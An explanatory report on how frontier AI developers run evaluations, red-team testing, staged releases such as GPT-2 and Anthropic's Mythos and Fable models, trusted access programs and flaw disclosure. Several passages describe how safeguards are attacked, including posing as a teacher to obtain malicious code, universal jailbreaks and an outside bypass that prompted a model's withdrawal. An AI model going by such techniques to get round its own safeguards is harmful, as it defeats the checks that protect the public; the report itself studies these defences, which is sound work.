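# Staged release, red-team testing, vulnerability disclosure and self-chosen evaluations: how AI developers' voluntary safety practices work and how well

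## The four practices and what makes them voluntary

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They use four practices to keep a new model from causing serious harm. They run safety evaluations, which they choose and score themselves. They pay people to attack the model and report what breaks, which is called red-team testing. They release the model in stages, first to a few users and later to more. They also take reports of flaws from outsiders, under rules about who learns of a flaw and when.

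Developers began most of these practices when no law required them. Governments have since asked for some of them and, in a few places, written parts of them into law. The word "voluntary" therefore covers very different situations. One company may be free to rewrite its policy at any time, while another risks a fine for departing from a policy it wrote itself.

### From a finished model to a flaw report

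When training ends, the developer's staff evaluate the model. Red teams then attack it, a limited group of users gets access, the model goes on general sale, and users report flaws.

A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, scored by a stated rule. For example, a developer might give the model a hundred programs, each with a known security hole, and count how many holes it finds without help. The developer learns from the score how capable the model is, and so how much damage it could do if someone misused it. The evaluation is self-chosen if the developer also picks the programs, the number of attempts and the score that counts as worrying.

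Most large developers tie such scores to decisions in a safety framework, a written policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards and release decisions. A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects harmful use or behavior, such as a filter that blocks answers containing nerve gas recipes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a third-party assessor, an organization outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI then delays release until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

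In red-team testing, people or programs act as adversaries and look for ways to make a system fail. Unlike an evaluation, it has no fixed list of tasks. If the system refuses a direct request for malicious code, a tester might pose as a teacher preparing a lesson and see whether it still refuses. Feigning a harmless purpose is one of the standard techniques that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes. The developer learns whether its safeguards work against someone who is trying to get around them.

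Staged release means making a model available in steps, to more users or with more functions at each step. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes access growing from roughly 50 organizations to 200. This kind of arrangement, which gives vetted users a model or functions that others cannot use, is called a trusted access program. It lets the developer see how the model behaves in real work before many people have the chance to misuse it.

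At general availability any customer may use the model on standard terms, typically by opening an account and paying. The developer can still add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. It loses that power if it publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), as Meta did with Llama 3, because anyone can then run a copy that the developer cannot recall.

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. A reader might learn from it that the model found sixty of the hundred security holes and that the company therefore added a monitor for hacking requests.

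A flaw report is a structured account of an undesirable behavior, whether or not it is a security vulnerability. For example, if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller when asked in Portuguese, a user can file a flaw report by sending the company the model version and the exact wording. Such reports help developers find problems that their own staff and the red teams missed. Security holes have an older custom, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker of a product privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline, such as ninety days. AI developers now receive reports about their own models and also send reports about security holes that those models find in other people's software.

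In practice, the work is less orderly than this sequence. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared specify when evaluations take place, typically during training, before deployment and again afterwards. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise divides the life of an AI system into design, testing and operation, in line with international standards. The report also warns that testing before deployment is a poor guide to how agents, the AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, will behave in use. If that is right, a clean result at the evaluation step is less conclusive than its place at the start of the sequence suggests, and developers have to rely more on the later steps.

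### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

On July 21, 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of the eight commitments in the text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), concern the practices described here.

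In the first commitment, the companies promised internal and external red-team testing for all major public releases of new models within scope. They agreed to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the effects of connecting a model to tools and physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination. In the fourth, they promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, including unsafe behavior, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programs. In the sixth, they promised to publish a report with every significant new release, covering their safety evaluations, the model's limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would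 be irresponsible.

The promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models used for comparison. Read literally, this allowed a company to release a model exactly as capable as GPT-4 without testing it. The text also sets no minimum number of testers or days of testing, and names no outside body to check the work. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them a first step toward binding obligations.

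The UK government encouraged AI developers to publish their safety policies before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Safety frameworks in their present form also date from 2023, when METR introduced the concept and the first company piloted one in September.

On May 21, 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI governance documents, shows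 that the signatories reaffirmed the main promises of 2023, including internal and external red-team testing, incentives for third parties to report flaws, and public reporting on capabilities and limitations.

The Seoul commitments added thresholds. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France, stating in advance the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below that point, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under the 2023 White House commitments, a company could test a model, publish alarming results and release it anyway without breaking its word.

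The companies kept considerable discretion, however. They choose the thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They may change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. As of December 2025, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories.

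Staged release appears in neither text, but companies added it through their own frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, summarizes several of them. Naver, a South Korean company, may respond to an identified risk by opening a system to authorized users only. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, includes phased rollouts among the safeguards for its third of four risk levels.

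### Four degrees of voluntariness

A practice can be based on a company's own policy, a public pledge, a government's request, or a legal duty to publish and follow a policy that the company writes itself. The table shows how these four bases differ.

| Basis of the practice | Who decides its content | What a developer risks by not doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own policy | The company, which may rewrite it at will | Criticism, if anyone notices |
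| Public pledge | Companies and governments, in negotiation | Reputation, and stricter rules later |
| Government request | The government proposes and the company may decline | No penalty, but perhaps goodwill or contracts |
| Legal duty to publish and follow a policy | The company, on subjects that the law lists | A fine |

The same test can fall at any of these levels. One example is testing whether a model can find a security hole and break in through it unaided. OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover hacking in their frameworks, while Anthropic's framework, in the version that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes, listed it only as under assessment. Companies following their own policies thus gave the same capability different weight. The July 2023 pledge included hacking among the five areas that red teams had to cover, so all seven companies had publicly undertaken to examine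 it, though each with tests of its own design.

The request came in June 2026 with President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. The order rules out reading this as a licensing requirement, so a company may still refuse, but a company that agrees no longer chooses the tests. Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) that the White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final, but released neither the document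 nor the metrics.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, brings the test to the fourth level. It requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, and "frontier" means a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The framework must describe how the company sets and checks thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight. If a company commits in its framework to running the hacking test before every release and then skips it, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million.

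The statute doesn't specify a hacking test or a passing score, though. A company that never promised the test in its framework can legally leave it out, so long as it describes some approach to the risk. A company that did promise the test can drop it later if it publishes the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days. The clause on cyberattacks covers only those without meaningful human oversight, so a company could reasonably read it as not requiring a test of how much the model helps a human hacker. Companies must now comply with their frameworks, but they still choose most of the content. California's legislators deliberately built on existing practice. In the bill's findings, they credit the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice, but object that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently.

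These levels are hard to separate in practice. TechTarget, a technology news publisher, doubts that the federal review will really be voluntary for companies that hold or want government contracts. A government request can also stop testing. The Trump administration asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but reversed itself in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

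Lawmakers can go further and require testing directly, as the European Union does for the most powerful models. They can also protect voluntary conduct through a safe harbor, a promise or rule that conduct meeting stated conditions will not lead to punishment or a lawsuit. For example, a company may promise not to sue researchers who report flaws under its published rules. Congress could also remove duties through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. If it passed a statute overriding state rules on frontier AI, the duties in SB 53 would lapse to the extent the statute covered them.

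### How to tell whether a practice works

A practice's legal basis is separate from its value. Evaluating a practice here means finding out whether developers carry it out, whether it finds problems, whether the findings change decisions, and whether harm decreases.

Developers have not always carried out the safety practices they volunteered for. Four major developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) repeated the report when developers made their next round of promises. Outside studies have since found that developers fulfilled their pledges unevenly.

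A developer can also run a test faithfully and learn nothing from it. If its staff give a model one attempt and no tools, a low score may understate what the model can do. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared commit developers to drawing out a model's full capabilities during evaluation. Red-team testing has the same ambiguity, since a team may fail to get past a model's safeguards because they are strong or because the team is weak.

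Some evidence suggests that findings change decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. They still chose to release the models, and adding safeguards costs a company much less than cancelling a launch. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment. The evidence would be much stronger if a company met those conditions and gave up a valuable product.

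All four practices aim to reduce harm, but that is the hardest of their effects to show. The catastrophes that developers most want to prevent are rare, so a year without one is little evidence that the safeguards work, and nobody can observe the same year without them. Someone blocked by one company's filter may also get the same help from another company's model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found a lack of evidence on how far safeguards reduce risk in real use. Researchers can more readily measure how often attacks on safeguards succeed, and that rate has been falling but remains relatively high.

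## Staged release: widening access step by step

Before release, a developer can learn how a model behaves with its own staff and with people hired to attack it, but not with millions of members of the public. Staged release lets the developer see how the model behaves with a small number of outside users before giving more people access.

A company can stage a release in several ways. It can publish a small version of a model before the large one, or give vetted organizations access before the public. It can hold back functions such as fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further and may let them remove its refusals. It can start with strict safeguards and loosen them later, or loosen them only for certain users. It can also run the model on its own servers before publishing the weights.

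Each stage needs entry conditions, monitoring, a criterion for moving on and a way to restrict access again. Suppose a company has a model that is unusually good at chemistry and opens it first to fifty university laboratories. Before the stage begins, the model must pass the company's safety evaluations and each laboratory must prove its identity. During the stage, the company stores conversations for thirty days and staff read those that a filter flags. The company decides in advance to admit pharmaceutical firms after three months if staff have found no attempt to make a poison and a red team has failed to get past the filter. If something goes wrong, it can close accounts or tighten the filter. The criterion matters most, because without one the company can decide afterwards that any result was good enough.

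### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

The practice got its name from OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In February OpenAI announced the model but published only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). In May it published a version with 355 million parameters and, MIT Technology Review reported, began to call its plan a staged release. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August and the full model on November 5.

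OpenAI used the time between releases to study the risks, with help from researchers at four partner institutions. In August OpenAI wrote that it planned to publish the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change this. It did not say which findings or how much misuse would change the plan.

OpenAI reported what it had learned when it made the final release. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07 out of 10, the one with 774 million scored 6.72 and the full model scored 6.91. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.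 OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also concluded that the field needed standards for studying bias.

These findings gave only modest support for releasing the full model. OpenAI compared it with the version just before it, which can understate the total change over several releases. The full model's credibility score was 0.19 points higher than that version's, but 0.84 points higher than the May version's. In August OpenAI had written that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and its own still fell well short. The absence of visible misuse was also weak evidence, because people ran the published versions on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor them. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every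 threat. It said it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have a test case of a complete staged release.

### Publishing a model or lending it

OpenAI could not take back any of the four versions once it had published their weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an alternative in which a developer lets people use a model without giving them the file, which they could copy. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

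Structured access requires two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what purpose. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from retraining the model to remove those limits or building a copy without them. Shevlane's early example is GPT-3. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, offered it to approved users, and could monitor their activity or end their access. GPT-2 does not qualify, since users could modify it freely. Releasing its smaller versions first was also a crude form of control, because a smaller model is worse at nearly everything, including harmless work.

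Holding back some of a model's files does not solve the problem either. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive answers, so they published the chatbot DialoGPT without the code that produces its text. Users who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot, and the rest got no text at all. Shevlane concludes that a developer cannot give users enough information for the good uses of a model without also enabling the bad ones.

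In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorts release methods into six levels of increasing openness: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. With hosted access, people use the model through the developer's website or app, while an API lets their own programs send it requests. Greater openness makes a model easier for outsiders to study and harder for its developer to control, whereas closed models concentrate power in a few rich companies. Among the systems Solaiman tracked from 2018 to 2022, large companies' releases became more closed after GPT-2.

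A developer can pass through several of these levels in turn, though not always when it plans to. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after twelve days. Hosting alone also does not make a model safe. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that an easy interface lets malicious people with few computer skills use a model, whether or not its weights are public.

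### How Anthropic withheld Mythos and then released it

Most frontier developers now keep their models on their own servers, so they stage releases mainly by gradually widening who can use a model and changing the safeguards on it. The clearest case is Anthropic's release of its Mythos models in 2026.

The first stage took place inside the company. Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable, so Anthropic reviewed an early version for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely on February 24. This was the company's first such review, and it was meant to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided not to put it on general sale, although its safety framework did not require this.

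On April 7 Anthropic instead gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than forty other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use the model only for defensive security work. They paid $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover their use. In early June Anthropic expanded the group to about 200 partners in more than fifteen countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

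Anthropic said it would offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Its May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), stated that no company, including Anthropic, had yet developed such safeguards. Eighteen days later, on June 9, Anthropic declared its safeguards robust enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

It supported this with test results, including that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks many kinds of forbidden behavior, and had found none. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, had made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic had not said beforehand what result would be good enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards had met a fixed standard or Anthropic had simply accepted the results it got. OpenAI's criterion in 2019 was similarly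 vague, though much less was at stake then.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on the same day. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model but differ in what Anthropic's safeguards allow.

In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to block too much rather than too little, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It hoped to narrow them later, which would be a further stage for models already on general sale. Mythos 5 came without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with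 the hacking safeguards but without those for biology and chemistry. It required all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic to be stored for thirty days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement for its November 2026 versions. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same model, and vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for access to Mythos.

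Anthropic had to withdraw the June release three days later. On June 12 the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger. Willison was running a script that queried Fable once a minute, and the first refusal came at 9:59 p.m. A developer that hosts its model can therefore withdraw it worldwide in less than five hours.

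Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model's return on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It had also found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Fable identified in Amazon's report. If so, the withdrawal prevented little harm, though it did show that the mechanism works. An outside report and a government order triggered the withdrawal, so the episode is not evidence that Anthropic's own monitoring would have prompted one.

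Trusted access programs apply the same idea in finer steps. OpenAI and Anthropic relax their safeguards for security professionals who prove their identity and describe their work. The table compares the access levels in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) with those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Who gets access | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
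|---|---|---|
| Anyone | GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | Public models with standard safeguards |
| Vetted defenders | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, for work such as analyzing malware and checking flaws | Defense Access, for similar work; individuals may apply |
| Vetted testers who break into systems with the owner's permission | GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview | Red Team Access, for organizations only, with up to 75 users |
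| Vetted testers of systems such as power grids | No separate level | Specialized Access, with up to 25 users; the US government takes part in the review |

OpenAI illustrates its levels of access with a published flaw in widely used web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a program that exploits the flaw. With Trusted Access, it writes one for a test environment but refuses to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live website. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

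Vetting gets stricter as the safeguards get weaker. An individual can get Anthropic's Defense Access with a government identity document and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, an organization must confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. It must also show evidence of its expertise, such as staff with recognized certificates. Anthropic forbids some activities at every level, including extortion and election interference, and may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

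The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how the safeguards of Claude Opus 5.5 performed at different access levels on fifty tasks from a hacking benchmark. They blocked all fifty tasks for users outside the program, 46 for those with Defense Access and none for those with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. At that level, protection depends almost entirely on choosing the right users and monitoring what they do.

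### What a clean pilot proves

Suppose a pilot ends without a single failure. How safe does that make the next stage? If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n conversations is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

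For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 30,000 conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. At 10 million public conversations a day, that would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the pilot cannot establish that. To lower the upper limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure, equal to three days of public traffic. A thousand minor failures a day, such as rude answers, may be tolerable, but even one response that helps someone make a nerve agent might be too many.

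The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every failure. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. And conversations are often not independent. If 50 companies hold 30,000 conversations in total, the developer has still observed only 50 companies. If all 50 behave well, the share of similar companies that would misuse the model could still be about 6%. With 200 companies, it could be 1.5%.

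A larger problem is that pilot users may not resemble later ones. Anthropic picked its Glasswing partners because it trusted them, so their good conduct is weak evidence of how criminals would behave. Their work also didn't really test the public safeguards, because people with permission to hack have no reason to disguise their requests, while attackers do. Attackers also change their methods when one fails. Even honest users bring a model new kinds of work as they discover what it can do.

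Anthropic had a partial answer to this. In April it announced that it would introduce its new safeguards with a less dangerous Opus model first (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The general public, including people with bad intentions, could then try to get past the safeguards while the model behind them was less capable of harm. This gives better evidence about attackers than a pilot with friendly users, but a criminal may try much harder to break the safeguards of a more valuable model.

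*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small test. The 3/n rule uses only whether the model failed in each conversation, whereas this method measures how close it came to failing. For each query, the researchers estimate the probability that the model's answer will be harmful, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, but it would probably look safe to a tester who tried it only once.

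Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability grows in a regular way with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. As n grows, −log Q(n) tends to shrink as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n shrinks it by the same factor. The researchers fit this relationship to the ten riskiest queries in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

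Suppose, using invented figures, that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 each have at least a 10<sup>−6</sup> probability of eliciting a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then have about a 1.7% chance of eliciting a harmful answer. A person who found that query and repeated it sixty times could expect one harmful answer, although the model had probably given none in the test.

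The main experiment concerned instructions for making nineteen dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, the researchers had a model generate 100,000 queries, and they used small samples of these to predict how risky the riskiest query would be in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to make predictions about 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% did. Forecasts that were too low, which give false reassurance, made up 34% of the total, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

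In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute. In a more realistic test, they sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of all attempts.

They also showed that many small risks can add up. For example, if 1,000 people each send a query with a 0.1% chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. A developer that looks only for queries that reliably elicit harmful answers would miss this risk.

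A factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about release, but it is more useful than knowing only that nothing has gone wrong so far. The method has been tested only at modest scale: the simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the tests, while real services handle billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries come from the same population as the test queries, and they did not study attackers who adapt. Their method therefore suits the ordinary use that a pilot can sample fairly, and red-team testing is still needed for determined attackers.

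### Objections

Stein-Perlman argues in the forum post *Staged release* that new models are rarely much more capable than those already available, so most releases have little need for stages to smooth the transition. A developer that evaluates its model properly, leaves a safety margin and monitors for misuse would gain little from adding them. But Stein-Perlman accepts that no laboratory did all of this very well, and that staging would matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse.

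Mythos Preview appears to have passed that point, and its advance was large. In a comparison that Willison quotes, Anthropic had two models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The objection remains reasonable for routine updates, as long as the developer compares each one with the last model it studied thoroughly. If it compares each update only with the previous one, it can repeat OpenAI's mistake with the GPT-2 scores.

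Withholding a model also achieves little if competitors soon have an equal one. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* called it OpenAI's answer to Mythos. Anthropic said it started Glasswing partly because it expected many companies to have such models soon and defenders would need a head start. Glasswing partners found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks, but the delay protects them only from the flaws that someone fixes before attackers get a comparable model.

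The head start also gives some companies an advantage over their competitors. Anthropic's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and could use the model before rivals outside the group. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Open applications reduce this problem but don't remove it. A small testing firm without an established accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers to get Anthropic's Red Team Access.

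Shevlane agrees that structured access gives developers power, but doubts that publishing models would distribute it. Anyone could use a model that everyone can download, but nobody would gain a say in how others use it. Those with money, data and legal authority may also benefit most. For example, an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor their employer. Shevlane would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further, proposing that regulators run the access tiers themselves. This would address the complaint that companies choose who benefits, but regulators would then need enough staff to vet security firms within days, as Anthropic tries to do.

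Limiting access to a model can also be good marketing. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers dismissed the withholding of GPT-2 as a publicity stunt, and the model looks harmless in hindsight. Willison notes that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he believes the caution over Mythos was justified. Some of the evidence came from outside Anthropic, as maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already begun to receive many good AI-written reports of real flaws. OpenAI adopted similar limits on April 30 after criticizing Anthropic's, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

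A company can have both a commercial motive and a sound safety reason for staging a release, and some stages have nothing to do with safety. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks at first because it did not know whether it had enough computing capacity. If companies published a criterion for each stage, outsiders could more easily tell safety delays from other delays.

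Open weights are the hardest case for staged release, because the developer cannot recall them once they are published. It can still offer the model as a hosted service first to learn how ordinary people use it. But this does not test whether the safeguards will hold after publication, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove them. Before publishing, the developer needs to know how much harm the model could do without safeguards, which it can test on its own computers.

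## Red-team testing: how it is run and what its results mean

A pilot with ordinary users reveals little about determined attackers, so developers also use red teams. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for the side that played the Soviet Union, and computer security specialists later adopted it. AI developers now use it for very different activities. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, in which some testers had about half an hour per task while others worked for six months or more.

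A system card often gives only a short red-team result, such as a statement that testers found no serious failures. The meaning of that statement depends on who the testers were, what they looked for and how long they had.

### The steps of an exercise

A red-team exercise starts with a threat model, which is a description of who might attack the system, what they want and what they can do. Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads a customer's email and pays bills. One possible attacker is a stranger who can email the customer and wants the assistant to pay a false invoice. Another is a customer who wants help writing a computer virus. If the team tests only whether the assistant will help write a virus, it won't find out whether a stranger's email can get a false invoice paid.

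Many developers set vaguer goals than this. Feffer and colleagues studied exercises run by Anthropic, DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and the hacker conference DEF CON and found that broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behavior, were more common than specific ones. Developers hoped that broad instructions would lead testers to explore many risks, but some testers who had little time kept returning to one area where the model failed easily.

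The company then chooses its testers. The table draws mainly on the six exercises.

| Testers | Usual access and time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Detailed knowledge of the system | May never recommend blocking a release, because of conflicting interests |
| Contracted experts | Often months, sometimes with a version that has no safeguards | The company's choice of experts shapes which risks they examine |
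| Crowd workers and the public | The same interface as customers, often for under an hour per task | Favor failures that are quick to find |
| Automated attackers | As many attempts as the computing budget allows | May repeat one pattern that works |

Outside experts may be readier than staff to recommend stopping a release, but they usually have no power to stop it.

Testers' access affects the result as much as their skill does. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), OpenAI gave government testers non-public tools and details of how its safeguards work. Testers with such help find flaws faster than an outsider would. This partly makes up for having less time than criminals, who can keep trying for as long as a model is on sale.

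Testers or company staff next rate the severity of each failure so the company can repair the worst ones first. Paying a stranger's invoice would be a critical failure for the email assistant, while revealing the time of a dental appointment might be minor. To repair a flaw, the company can retrain the model, add a filter or change the product, for example by having the customer confirm every payment. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes or better classifiers.

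A retest should repeat the old attacks to check whether the repair stops them, and add new ones because a filter may block one wording and miss another. Testers also need to try harmless requests, because a repair can make the model refuse those too.

Finally, the company decides whether the remaining failures are acceptable. It might decide in advance not to launch the assistant while a stranger can trigger a payment. Testers found problematic behavior in all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, but none of the exercises led to a decision to withhold the model.

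### Human and automated attackers in 2022

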